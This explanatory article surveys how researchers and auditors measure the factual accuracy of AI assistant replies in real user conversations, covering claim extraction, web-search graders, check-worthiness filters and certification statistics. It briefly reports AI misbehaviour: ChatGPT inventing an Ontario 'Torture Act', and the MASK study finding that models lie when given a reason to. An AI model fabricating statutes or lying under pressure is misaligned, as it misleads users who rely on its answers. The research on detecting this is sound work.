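# Establishing ground truth for the factual accuracy of AI answers in live user conversations

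## What it means to check AI answers in real conversations

Measuring the factual accuracy of an AI system in real conversations means taking replies it gave to users, picking out the statements of fact, and finding out which are true. The usual result is an error rate, the share of statements or replies that were wrong. Developers use such rates to compare models, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model. An outside auditor could use one to tell the public how far to trust a product. Real conversations don't come with reference answers, so somebody has to establish the truth of each statement afterwards, and for many statements the conversation and the open web don't provide enough information to do so.

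An invented conversation shows why, and serves as the example from here on. A user writes: "I take sertraline and my GP in Leeds wants to add tramadol for back pain. Is that safe, and what will the prescription cost?" Sertraline is an antidepressant and tramadol an opioid painkiller. The reply, also invented, makes five statements:

- (a) Tramadol first went on sale in Germany in 1977.
- (b) Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the signalling chemical serotonin.
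- (c) At the user's 50 mg dose, that risk is low.
- (d) A prescription item in England costs £9.90.
- (e) British doctors prescribe opioids too readily.

Statement (a) is easy to check because the date is public and will never change. *The Investigation of Tramadol Dependence with No History of Substance Abuse* and *Review of Structural Modification and Development of Novel Tramadol Derivatives* both give 1977.

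The other four are harder, each for its own reason:

- Statement (b) takes specialist knowledge. A training page from the UK medicines regulator, MHRA's *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRI)*, supports it, but only for a reader who knows that sertraline belongs to that class of drugs.
- Statement (c) rests on a dose that the user never gave. *Serious adverse drug events associated with psychotropic treatment* cites an estimate that 0.09% to 0.23% of people exposed to serotonin-raising drugs develop the syndrome, which does not settle the risk for this patient.
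- Statement (d) depends on the date. The charge last rose in May 2024, and the government has frozen it for 2026/27, according to its press release *Chancellor freezes charges to keep prescriptions under a tenner*.
- Statement (e) turns on the words "too readily", and no count of prescriptions can say how many is too many.

### Why benchmark scores do not answer the question

Many published figures on AI accuracy come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions chosen because their answers can be known. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes how Google chose questions for a suite of four tests. For one test, which asks models to recall facts without searching the web, the team started with questions that many users had shown an interest in. They kept those with a single, short, unambiguous answer that Wikipedia supports and that will not change over time.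 For another test, which allows web search, three people had to agree that each answer was correct, that it was the only correct answer, and that it was unlikely to change within five years.

If statement (a) were turned into a question, it would pass these filters. Statement (d) would probably fail the five-year rule. Statement (e) has no single answer, and statement (c) could never have become a question because the answer depends on one patient in Leeds.

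Benchmark builders also select for difficulty. Cheng and colleagues threw out every recall question that any of five freely downloadable models had answered correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of an older set of short factual questions, cut 4,326 questions to 3,095 by allowing only one per source page. Where several questions shared a page, its builders preferred one that three leading models of the time had all got wrong. Benchmarks therefore leave out claims that nobody can settle and over-represent questions that models fail. GPT-5 answered 55.8% of the FACTS recall questions correctly, but there is no formula for converting that score into the share of false claims in what it told its users.

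Live traffic also has a different make-up. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, drew 3,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from a public collection, leaving out mathematics and coding, and sorted the users' messages by task. Only 33.5% asked for information outright. Creative writing made up 18.8% and editing 15.8%, and the replies to such requests contained factual claims too. One user wanted a fake lawsuit for two dollars over a punch in an Ontario park, and ChatGPT cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist. A set of quiz questions would not have caught that. (Whether an invented statute counts as an error in a document that the user called fake is less obvious.)

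### The steps of a check

The work runs in this order:

1. Sample. The checker draws replies at random from de-identified traffic, meaning real conversations from which the developer has removed names, account links and other identifying details.
2. Extract. A language model or a person lists the factual claims in each reply, that is, the statements that are true or false whatever anyone would prefer. What belongs on that list is a problem in itself.
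3. Verify. A grader, nowadays usually a language model with web search, looks for evidence on each claim.
4. Label. The grader marks each claim true, false or unresolved. "Unresolved" means that the procedure could establish neither.
5. Aggregate. The checker turns the labels into a rate. The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of replies with at least one false claim.

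OpenAI followed the middle steps closely when it tested GPT-5 on prompts from two public benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each reply. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten by searching the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

Suppose a grader labels (a), (b) and (d) true and cannot resolve (c) or (e). The claim-level error rate for the reply is then zero out of three. A stricter grader of the same reply might call (c) false because the user never mentioned 50 mg. The rate would then be one out of four, and the reply would count as faulty at the response level.

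### Truthfulness, honesty and groundedness

An error rate of this kind measures truthfulness, which is whether statements match the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true, and as honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. A statement is grounded if it matches a text that somebody has supplied, such as a contract that the user wants summarised.

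An answer about the prescription charge can be grounded and honest but still false. *NHS prescription charges from 1 May 2024* (2024) announced a rise of 25 pence to £9.90, so an item cost £9.65 before that date. If the developer's software gives the model an old leaflet with the £9.65 figure, and the model repeats it to a user today, the reply is grounded because it matches the leaflet. It is also honest if the model took the leaflet to be right, but the figure is out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite case, an answer that is true of the world but unfaithful to the document. The document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the document puts them, and the model answers Paris.

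Of these properties, only truthfulness needs ground truth about the world. Testing groundedness requires only the document, while testing honesty requires some way to find out what the model takes to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model a reason to lie about a fact, then asked it about the same fact three times without that pressure. They counted the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers, and measured accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a low error rate is poor evidence that a model is honest.

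There is a case for requiring honesty rather than truthfulness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a system can always say what it believes, but no system knows everything about its surroundings, so truthfulness may be too much to demand. Honesty is hard to audit, however. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues add that if training rewards a convenient falsehood and also punishes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. A sincere mistake can also do as much damage as a lie, for example to a patient deciding whether to take two drugs together.

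### Ground truth and the labels that stand in for it

Ground truth is what is actually the case. Checkers have no record of it, so they test graders against reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels are verdicts, usually from people who have reviewed the evidence, and they can be wrong. When OpenAI reviewed the claims where its grader and its human checkers disagreed, it found that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did.

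Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Sensitivity, as used here, is the share of true claims that the grader labels true, and specificity is the share of false claims that it labels false. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 claims, excluding unresolved ones.

| | Grader labels it true | Grader labels it false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Claim is false | 20 | 80 | 100 |

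Sensitivity is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Specificity is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The grader is right about 935 of the 1,000 claims, but it labels 125 false when only 100 are, so a developer who trusted it would report an error rate of 12.5% instead of 10%. In a real test the rows come from reference labels, and any mistakes in those labels distort sensitivity and specificity.

### What a certificate would have to specify

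A certified accuracy rate is a published statement that, with a given confidence, the error rate in a defined set of conversations is below a given limit. In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed standards of truthfulness for AI and two kinds of institution to uphold them. Certification bodies would assess a system before its release, which would require thorough access to the system and a guarantee that the developer then released the same one. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements after release, when somebody challenged them, and would need a record of what the system had said and in what context. Either kind of body could be set up by industry or by law.

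Their standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. In the sertraline reply, nobody reading the conversation can tell whether (c) is false, because the user may take 50 mg. But any competent system could have noticed that the user gave no dose, so (c) is arguably the most negligent of the five statements, which a plain error rate would not show.

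Evans and colleagues also noted that the choice of measure affects developers' incentives. An auditor could count falsehoods per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. If the auditor divides by the number of claims, a developer can improve the score by padding replies with obvious truths. Statement (a), which the user did not ask for, is padding of this kind. People hired to test a system before release may also behave differently from its users, so Evans and colleagues suggested examining perhaps the first few hundred real conversations after release, with the users' consent. The objection they took most seriously was that whoever decides what counts as true could use that power for censorship or propaganda.

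A certificate has a definite meaning only if it states the population, the unit, the error limit and the confidence. For example, it could read, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of the factual claims in this assistant's English-language replies to UK users in October 2026 were false."

The population is the set of conversations that the statement covers, here defined by language, country and month. A certificate for October is weak evidence of accuracy after the developer replaces the model in November, or in a language the certificate didn't cover, such as Welsh. The unit is the thing counted, such as a claim or a reply, and the choice affects how accurate the assistant appears. If every reply contains five claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, the assistant is 98% accurate by claim, but about 9.6% of its replies contain at least one falsehood.

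The error limit and the confidence level determine how many claims an auditor must check to issue the certificate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 claims at random, each from a different conversation, and finds none false. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 claims with no errors. These calculations assume that every label is correct. The grader in the table mislabels 5% of true claims as false, so it would report about 15 errors in a sample of 300 even if the assistant had made none. The auditor would need to correct for this statistically before certifying anything.

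## Which statements in a reply count as factual claims

The five statements (a) to (e) are already the result of some editing. The user saw running text, and somebody had to turn it into a list before anyone could check it. Suppose the reply read like this:

> Good question! Tramadol first went on sale in Germany in 1977. Taking it with sertraline raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the signalling chemical serotonin. At your 50 mg dose, that risk is low. In England, the prescription will cost £9.90. British doctors prescribe opioids too readily, so ask about alternatives. In short, the combination does raise the risk of serotonin syndrome.

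Turning this into a list of claims takes four steps:

1. Split. Software cuts the text into sentences, seven in this case.
2. Select. The extractor, usually a language model, drops whatever is not a factual claim. "Good question!" goes, and so does the advice to ask about alternatives. What remains of that sentence is (e), which most extractors would drop as an opinion.
3. Decontextualize. This means rewriting each claim so that a checker can understand it without the rest of the conversation. "It" becomes "tramadol", and "that risk" becomes "the risk of serotonin syndrome from taking tramadol with sertraline".
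4. Merge. The last sentence repeats (b), so the extractor counts the two as one claim.

That leaves four claims, (a) to (d). Another extractor could reasonably insist on one piece of information per claim, and its list would have nine entries:

- Tramadol first went on sale in Germany.
- Tramadol first went on sale in 1977.
- Taking tramadol with sertraline raises the risk of serotonin syndrome.
- Serotonin syndrome is an excess of serotonin.
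- Serotonin syndrome is dangerous.
- Serotonin is a signalling chemical.
- The user takes a 50 mg dose.
- At a 50 mg dose, the risk of serotonin syndrome is low.
- A prescription item in England costs £9.90.

Both lists are faithful to the reply, but they produce different error rates even when the same strict grader, who rejects the invented dose, judges the reply the same way. On the short list, one claim in four is false, as before, so the error rate is 25%. On the long list, the grader rejects only "The user takes a 50 mg dose", so the error rate is 11%.

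### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed checking "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They considered whole sentences too coarse because the average ChatGPT sentence in their data held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Their score for a reply is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. This assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They tested the method on biographies checked against Wikipedia, where these assumptions roughly hold.

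Factual claims are harder to identify in conversations. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that FActScore left pronouns unresolved, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." A successor called SAFE rewrote vague references but still extracted everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. Scores based on such lists are easy to game. *Core* (2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

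Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim describes a single event or state and keeps the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, to resolve pronouns during extraction. Three human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements.

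The drawback was that some content was left out. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extractors over the same 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. These included their own extractor, Claimify, and DnD, which splits sentences into claims and decontextualizes them in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
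|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The longest list is almost four times the length of the shortest. VeriScore rarely included anything it shouldn't have but missed 44% of the verifiable details, while DnD captured nearly everything, including most of the opinions. (Claimify's developers ran this comparison themselves and had a language model score most of it, though they checked samples by hand.)

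Claimify's main novelty is how it handles ambiguity. Before splitting a sentence, it checks whether readers would agree on what the sentence means. If they wouldn't, it discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. This avoids attributing claims to the assistant that it may not have made, but it can also leave errors unchecked. In the sertraline reply, "your 50 mg dose" could refer to either drug. If Claimify judged the phrase ambiguous, it would drop the sentence, which contains the reply's most careless statement, and the error rate would fall to zero out of three.

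Metropolitansky and Larson also changed the test for decontextualization. Earlier researchers asked people whether a claim made sense on its own, but a claim can make sense and still mislead a checker. Suppose John Smith was talking only about electric vehicles on one podcast, and the claim reads "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find him opposing regulation of something else and label the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, checked both versions against the web, and counted missing context as harmful if it changed the verdict. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. The prescription charge claim could easily have this problem, since without a date "an item costs £9.90" might lead a checker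 to a page from before the last rise.

### How finely to split

Splitting an answer into atomic facts can make it easier to check, but splitting too finely can make the check less accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared splitting with no splitting on ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the checker's accuracy on supported answers and on unsupported ones. GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% when it checked each answer whole, 67.3% with VeriScore's lists, which averaged 5.05 claims per answer, and 57.9% with FActScore's, which averaged 8.69. Each split makes the individual claims simpler but can lose context or change the meaning. Splitting tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. If that pattern still holds, very fine lists are poorly suited to today's graders.

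*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts helped when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for each part made almost no difference on one dataset, and splitting without matched evidence made the verdicts clearly worse on another.

Recent methods try to split text neither too finely nor too coarsely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to split text at the level of detail its checker handles best. The model first identifies relations such as cause, time and comparison so that splitting preserves them. Across six test settings, it produced an average of 8.14 claims per text, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's method and 1.66 for a rival that seldom splits text at all. This improved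 the verdicts, but it makes the number of claims depend on the checker, so it is harder to compare developers who use different checkers.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps each claim whole but scores its parts separately. The paper's example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats this sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it false. TriQua treats it as a core statement with two qualifiers, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units false. TriQua also removes repeated units, which would otherwise inflate the denominator. Its scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores on ChatGPT biographies. But the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, so the comparison favoured methods that count small units.

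*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a cruder rule, in which the extractor lists at most ten claims per reply, however long the reply is. The extractor must also copy each claim as written, because a language model asked to paraphrase may silently correct the error that the checker is meant to find.

None of this work has established a correct number of claims for a given reply. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural stopping point, since "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also contains the claim "California exists". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atomic claims.

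### What happened with real conversations

The WildClaims dataset shows how much these choices matter in real conversations. Joko and colleagues drew it from WildChat, a corpus of more than a million real exchanges with ChatGPT that outsiders can study in place of a company's private logs. Their sample has 3,000 English conversations containing 7,587 replies. They left out mathematics and coding, which made up a fifth of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, because checking them requires other tools.

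The study ran two extractors on every reply, both using GPT-4.1. One was a simple prompt asking for self-contained factual claims, and the other was VeriScore.

| | Simple prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims found | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Claims per reply | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Sampled claims that people judged check-worthy | 40% | 64% |
| Agreement between the two people (kappa) | 0.672 | 0.580 |

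VeriScore produced the shortest list of claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, but by far the longer of the two lists here. The two tests used different texts, models and rival methods, but they show that a strict written definition doesn't guarantee a short list.

The effect on an error rate could be large. If both lists contained the same 900 false claims, the error rate would be 2.9% with the simple prompt and 1.0% with VeriScore. In practice, the longer list would probably contain more false claims, so the gap might be smaller, but measuring it would require checking both lists.

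Switching to the response-level error rate does not avoid the problem, because a longer list of claims gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 5% of true claims as false, independently of one another. It would then report at least one error in about 19% of accurate replies with four claims, and in about 46% of those with twelve.

Joko and colleagues also wanted to know how many conversations contained a check-worthy claim, meaning a factual claim that matters enough, and is open enough to doubt, to be worth verifying. Two of them independently labelled 100 claims from each extractor, and a third person broke ties. Cohen's kappa, the last row of the table, measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

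κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each says yes. For the simple prompt, one person judged 43% of claims check-worthy and the other 41%. By chance they would both say yes 0.43 × 0.41 = 17.6% of the time and both say no 0.57 × 0.59 = 33.6% of the time, so p_e is about 51%. A kappa of 0.672 then means that they agreed on 84 claims out of 100, and VeriScore's kappa of 0.580 means that they agreed on 80. Two people working on the same project with the same definition still disagreed about one claim in five or six.

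The team used these labels to estimate the minimum share of conversations with a check-worthy claim. They treated each conversation as having at most one claim, and multiplied the share of conversations with any claim by the share of claims that people judged check-worthy. That gives 45.1% × 40% = 18% with the simple prompt and 79.0% × 64% = 51% with VeriScore. The samples are small, and with sampling error alone, the 18% could be anywhere from about 14% to 22%.

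A looser estimate used language models to judge every claim. When a claim on VeriScore's list counted as check-worthy if either of two classifiers picked it, 76.4% of conversations contained at least one. This is probably too high, because the combined classifiers marked 92% of VeriScore's claims as check-worthy, whereas people chose 64% of their sample. Even by the lowest estimate, nearly one conversation in five included something worth verifying. By the looser method, 41% to 58% of replies to creative-writing requests contained a check-worthy claim.

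### Whether to check only the claims that matter

Filtering claims by check-worthiness removes trivial ones, such as that cows drink water, which nobody needs to verify and which only enlarge the denominator of the accuracy rate. A patient cares more about (b) and (c) than about the year tramadol went on sale. Filtering also saves money. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 for each claim that its annotators verified from scratch. At that price, checking the longer WildClaims list would cost about $680,000.

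The objection is that whoever designs the filter can choose the error rate, since filters that give different rates can each be reasonably justified. In the sertraline reply, the four-claim list gives an error rate of 25%. Removing (a) as trivia raises the rate to 33%, and keeping only the medical claims raises it to 50%. Removing (c), on the ground that nobody can verify a patient's private dose, lowers it to zero.

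It happens with large datasets too. One of Joko and colleagues' two classifiers marked 51.5% of VeriScore's claims as check-worthy and the other marked 91.3%. If the false claims survived both filters, the first would report an error rate almost 1.8 times as high as the second. And if a filter tends to remove false claims, the rate falls for no good reason. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of which claims were relevant with those of two annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the claims that the model had called relevant but only 55% of those it had called irrelevant. They had instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which makes the second figure more worrying. (The sample deliberately balanced different kinds of claim, so these shares won't hold for ordinary text.)

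People don't apply such filters consistently either. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) asked annotators to judge claims in hateful and other messages, and their agreement on check-worthiness was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. The annotators in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) agreed most readily on clear facts and plainly vague statements, and disagreed mainly over claims they could read in more than one way. A developer would also have the most freedom in deciding whether to count those ambiguous claims.

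Metropolitansky and Larson avoid check-worthiness for this reason and ask only whether a statement is verifiable. This is an improvement, but it still takes judgement. When three annotators first marked which sentences contained a factual claim, their alpha was 0.44, and practice and discussion raised it to 0.72. A better remedy is to label importance, as the $7.50 project did, instead of deleting whatever seems unimportant. An auditor could then publish one rate for all claims and another for the important ones. The rule for deciding importance would have to be fixed before anyone saw the verdicts, and preferably someone other than the developer would apply it.

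### Hard cases

The definition of a factual claim works well for (a) and badly for a good deal of what chatbots write.

A sentence about an invented knight in a story is not a claim about the world, so an extractor should skip it. Song and colleagues' extractor found only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in AI-written stories, against 0.92 in replies to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations. But the stories averaged 34 sentences, so that is still about one claim per story. In WildChat, one user asked how English knights and samurai would "realistically" have treated each other in the 14th century, and ChatGPT's answer relied on a samurai code called Bushido. The encounter is imaginary, but whether samurai of that period had such a code is a question of history, and the user had asked for the history to be right.

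The mock lawsuit with its invented Torture Act is harder. "Ontario has a Torture Act" is either true or false, but the definition doesn't cover whether the reply asserted it. The claimant and defendant had placeholder names that nobody would take for real people, but the statute had a realistic citation, "RSO 1990, c T.21". A reader using the document as a template could easily copy the citation into a real complaint. That seems reason enough to count the statement as a factual claim, with a note that it appeared in fiction the user had requested. Role play needs the same care, because extractors can miss who is speaking. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), which tested a language model on tweets, found that the model sometimes took sarcasm literally or attributed a quotation to the person quoting it.

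Methods differ on whether hedged statements count as claims. Claimify's selection step drops "This could revolutionize transplantation" as speculation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that counts opinions and predictions as claims and requires the model to preserve any uncertainty. Keeping hedged statements, with their hedges intact, is safer for medical answers. Evidence can confirm that "Taking both drugs can cause serotonin syndrome", but shortening "can cause" to "causes" would make the claim false. Excluding every hedged statement would also reward a developer for training its model to write "could" more often.

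Advice raises a similar problem because it can imply a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a recommendation is not a factual claim. If the assistant had answered "Go ahead and take both", it would have implied that the combination was safe, which is what the user had asked about. An extractor following the annotators' rule would still extract no claims, and the reply would not count toward the claim-level error rate.

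Premises are hard to handle because a reply can rely on them without stating them. "At your 50 mg dose" assumes that the user takes 50 mg but doesn't say so. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* describes the same problem in a tweet that began "President-Elect Biden plans", which assumes that Biden won the election. The model sometimes listed such background claims and sometimes didn't, for no clear reason. In the sertraline reply, that inconsistency could determine whether the invented dose is listed. If the user had supplied the dose, repeating it would be weak evidence of the assistant's accuracy, and counting it as a correct claim would inflate the accuracy score. An extractor therefore needs the user's message as well as the reply. It should also list false premises that the assistant accepts, because a user who is wrong about a drug can reasonably take an answer based on the mistake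 as confirmation.

Extracting claims from a reply doesn't reveal what the reply omits. If the reply had given only the year and the price, every claim in it would be true, but the patient would not have learned about serotonin syndrome. FActScore measures only the share of stated facts that are supported, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. VeriScore also penalizes replies with too few supported claims, but any supported claim counts, so more facts about tramadol's history could make up for the missing warning. *DECOR* (2026), a method for detecting deception, did detect an omission when a model promoting a private college left out its lack of elite partnerships. This was possible because the experimenters had put that fact in the prompt. A checker working on real conversations has no such reference and would have to decide what a good answer needed to include.

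A set of true claims can still give a false account of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a language model retell them in a different order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup and before his former partner's outing with someone else. The reordered version makes the outing seem to provoke the violence. Across 1,303 summaries, the researchers measured how often each checker scored the original above the reordered version. Using GPT-4o mini, FActScore's method of checking claims separately did so 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model did so 64.2% of the time when it read the whole text. Current models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a stronger grader won't help if it receives each claim separately,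 because it can't check the order of events.

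## How automated fact-checkers reach a verdict

With the claims on a list, a grader can start looking for evidence. Graders differ in their details, but most current ones run some version of this loop on each claim:

1. Query. The grader turns the claim into one or more web searches.
2. Retrieve. It collects the results, either as snippets (the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link) or as full pages.
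3. Select. It keeps the passages that bear on the claim.
4. Repeat or stop. If those passages don't settle the matter and the search budget allows, it writes a better query and goes back to step 2.
5. Compare. It checks each part of the claim, such as names, dates, numbers and places, against the passages.
6. Label. It answers true if the evidence supports every part, false if the evidence contradicts any part, and unresolved otherwise.

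Much of the trouble comes from steps 2 and 6. Some graders see too little of each page, and graders follow different rules when they find no evidence.

### OpenAI's procedure, applied to claim (a)

OpenAI published the two prompts it used to grade GPT-5 on public test questions, so outsiders can follow that procedure closely. When listing the claims in a reply, o3 is instructed to ignore fiction, list repeated claims only once, replace pronouns with names, and keep only claims relevant to the user's prompt. The instances of o3 that check these claims, in batches of ten, also receive the user's prompt and the full reply, and can make up to three web searches per claim. They support each verdict of "true", "false" or "unsure" with links, extracts and an explanation.

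Claim (a), that tramadol first went on sale in Germany in 1977, would be on the list. The user mentioned tramadol without asking about its history, but OpenAI treats a claim as relevant if its subject appears in the prompt or relates to something there. The sertraline reply contains fewer than ten claims, so they would all fit in one batch.

For (a), o3 might search for "tramadol first sold Germany year". Including "1977" in the query would favour pages that contain that year, whether or not it is right. Suppose the results include the two pharmacology papers that give 1977 and a third page that gives the year chemists first made the compound. A careless grader could mistake the third page for a contradiction, although it describes a different event. A careful grader would set that page aside, check that the papers' wording means the same as "went on sale", and answer "true" after a single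 search.

Two of the instructions are meant to keep mistakes in the listing step from being counted as errors in the reply. If the evidence contradicts the claim as listed but not the sentence in the reply, o3 should not count an error. Before it answers "false", it must explain how the evidence contradicts both. It should answer "unsure" if the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive.

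Batching saves money because the grader can use one source for several claims, but it may reduce accuracy. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a different grader, DeepFact-Eval, on sentences from AI-written research reports. It judged 83.4% of the sentences correctly when it checked them one at a time, at $1.16 each, and 76.3% when it checked them ten at a time, at $0.21 each.

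Almost all of the loss was on unsupported claims. The published figures imply that about 612 of every 1,000 test claims were supported. When the grader checked claims in groups of ten, it approved 545 of those. But its precision, the share of its approvals that were right, was only 76.4%, so it must also have approved about 168 of the 388 unsupported claims. Its specificity, the share of unsupported claims it rejected, was therefore about 57%, compared with about 76% when it checked claims one at a time. Research reports are harder to check than most chat replies, and o3 may handle batches better than DeepFact-Eval did. Still, an auditor who wants to batch claims should first test how batching affects the grading of unsupported ones.

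### From snippets to full pages

Many of today's graders are based on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a reply into atomic facts and runs five Google searches on each, choosing each query based on the earlier results. A language model then decides whether the results support the fact. But SAFE uses only the search snippets, so it can miss evidence in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long page.

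*FactBench*, also from 2024, applied a similar loop to prompts that real people had typed. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Their grader, VERIFY, first sorts the contents of a reply into types such as facts, instructions, disclaimers and questions, and checks only the factual ones. It refines its search query over five rounds and labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable. It then gives the reply a hallucination score:

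H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

Here U is the number of unsupported statements, D the number of undecidable ones, and V the number of statements checked. A reply with nine checked statements, one unsupported and two undecidable, scores (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Dividing by the square root of V instead of V reduces how much the true statements in a long reply offset its errors.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,000 prompts whose replies scored worst, so its prompts are real but not typical. They had already filtered out prompts of little interest to other people, which might have excluded a question about one patient's drugs in Leeds.

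Four graders scored the same models' replies. On the hardest prompts, the share of GPT-4o's statements that counted as factual was 57.1% with FActScore's method, 67.4% with SAFE, 75.7% with VERIFY and 87.4% with Factcheck-GPT. The gap arises partly because the methods split text differently and partly because they handle missing evidence differently. When a search finds nothing, Factcheck-GPT falls back on its language model's stored knowledge, while VERIFY labels the statement "undecidable". On a shared list of statements, people agreed with 84.6% of Factcheck-GPT's "factual" verdicts and 75.1% of VERIFY's. The fallback therefore worked quite well in that test, but it is a poor basis for an audit because the grader then relies on a model's memory, as the assistant did when it wrote the reply.

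Newer graders open the pages they find. The judge that Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built for *HALLUHARD* runs up to five rounds of searches. In each round it gets five results and typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF. It keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all, and checks whether the source that the assistant cited exists as described and whether that source supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that searches the web itself.

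### What agreement with people can show

Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its labels with human labels. In the best-known comparison, Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They re-examined 100 of the disagreements and reported that SAFE was right in 76.

These results suggest that SAFE was better than the annotators, but they don't give its accuracy. If q is the share of the agreed labels that are right, SAFE's accuracy is

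0.72 × q + 0.28 × 0.76

This comes to 93% if every agreed label is right, 86% if 90% are, and 79% if 80% are. Re-examining disagreements provides no information about q, the share of agreed labels that are right, because a person and a grader who make the same mistake don't disagree. The GPT-5 grader agreed with people 75% of the time in a check on production traffic, but that check also doesn't show how many of the agreed labels were right.

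Planted claims can show how often a human specialist and an AI fact-checker make mistakes on the same claims. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers, most of them sentences altered to contain an error, among the claims they gave to specialists. They compared each specialist's first verdict with that of an AI agent. Both were right on 44.8% of the planted claims and both were wrong on 11.2%, so of the claims that both got right or both got wrong, they got one in five wrong. That figure is probably too high for ordinary chat, since the planted errors were subtle and the material technical, but it shows that shared mistakes can be common.

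Lopsided data can also produce high agreement. If 95% of claims are true, a grader that labels everything true will agree with perfect annotators 95% of the time and catch no errors. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this imbalance in the human check of their grader in *To Call or Not to Call*, a study of when models should use search. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than agreement because they measure missed errors and false alarms separately.

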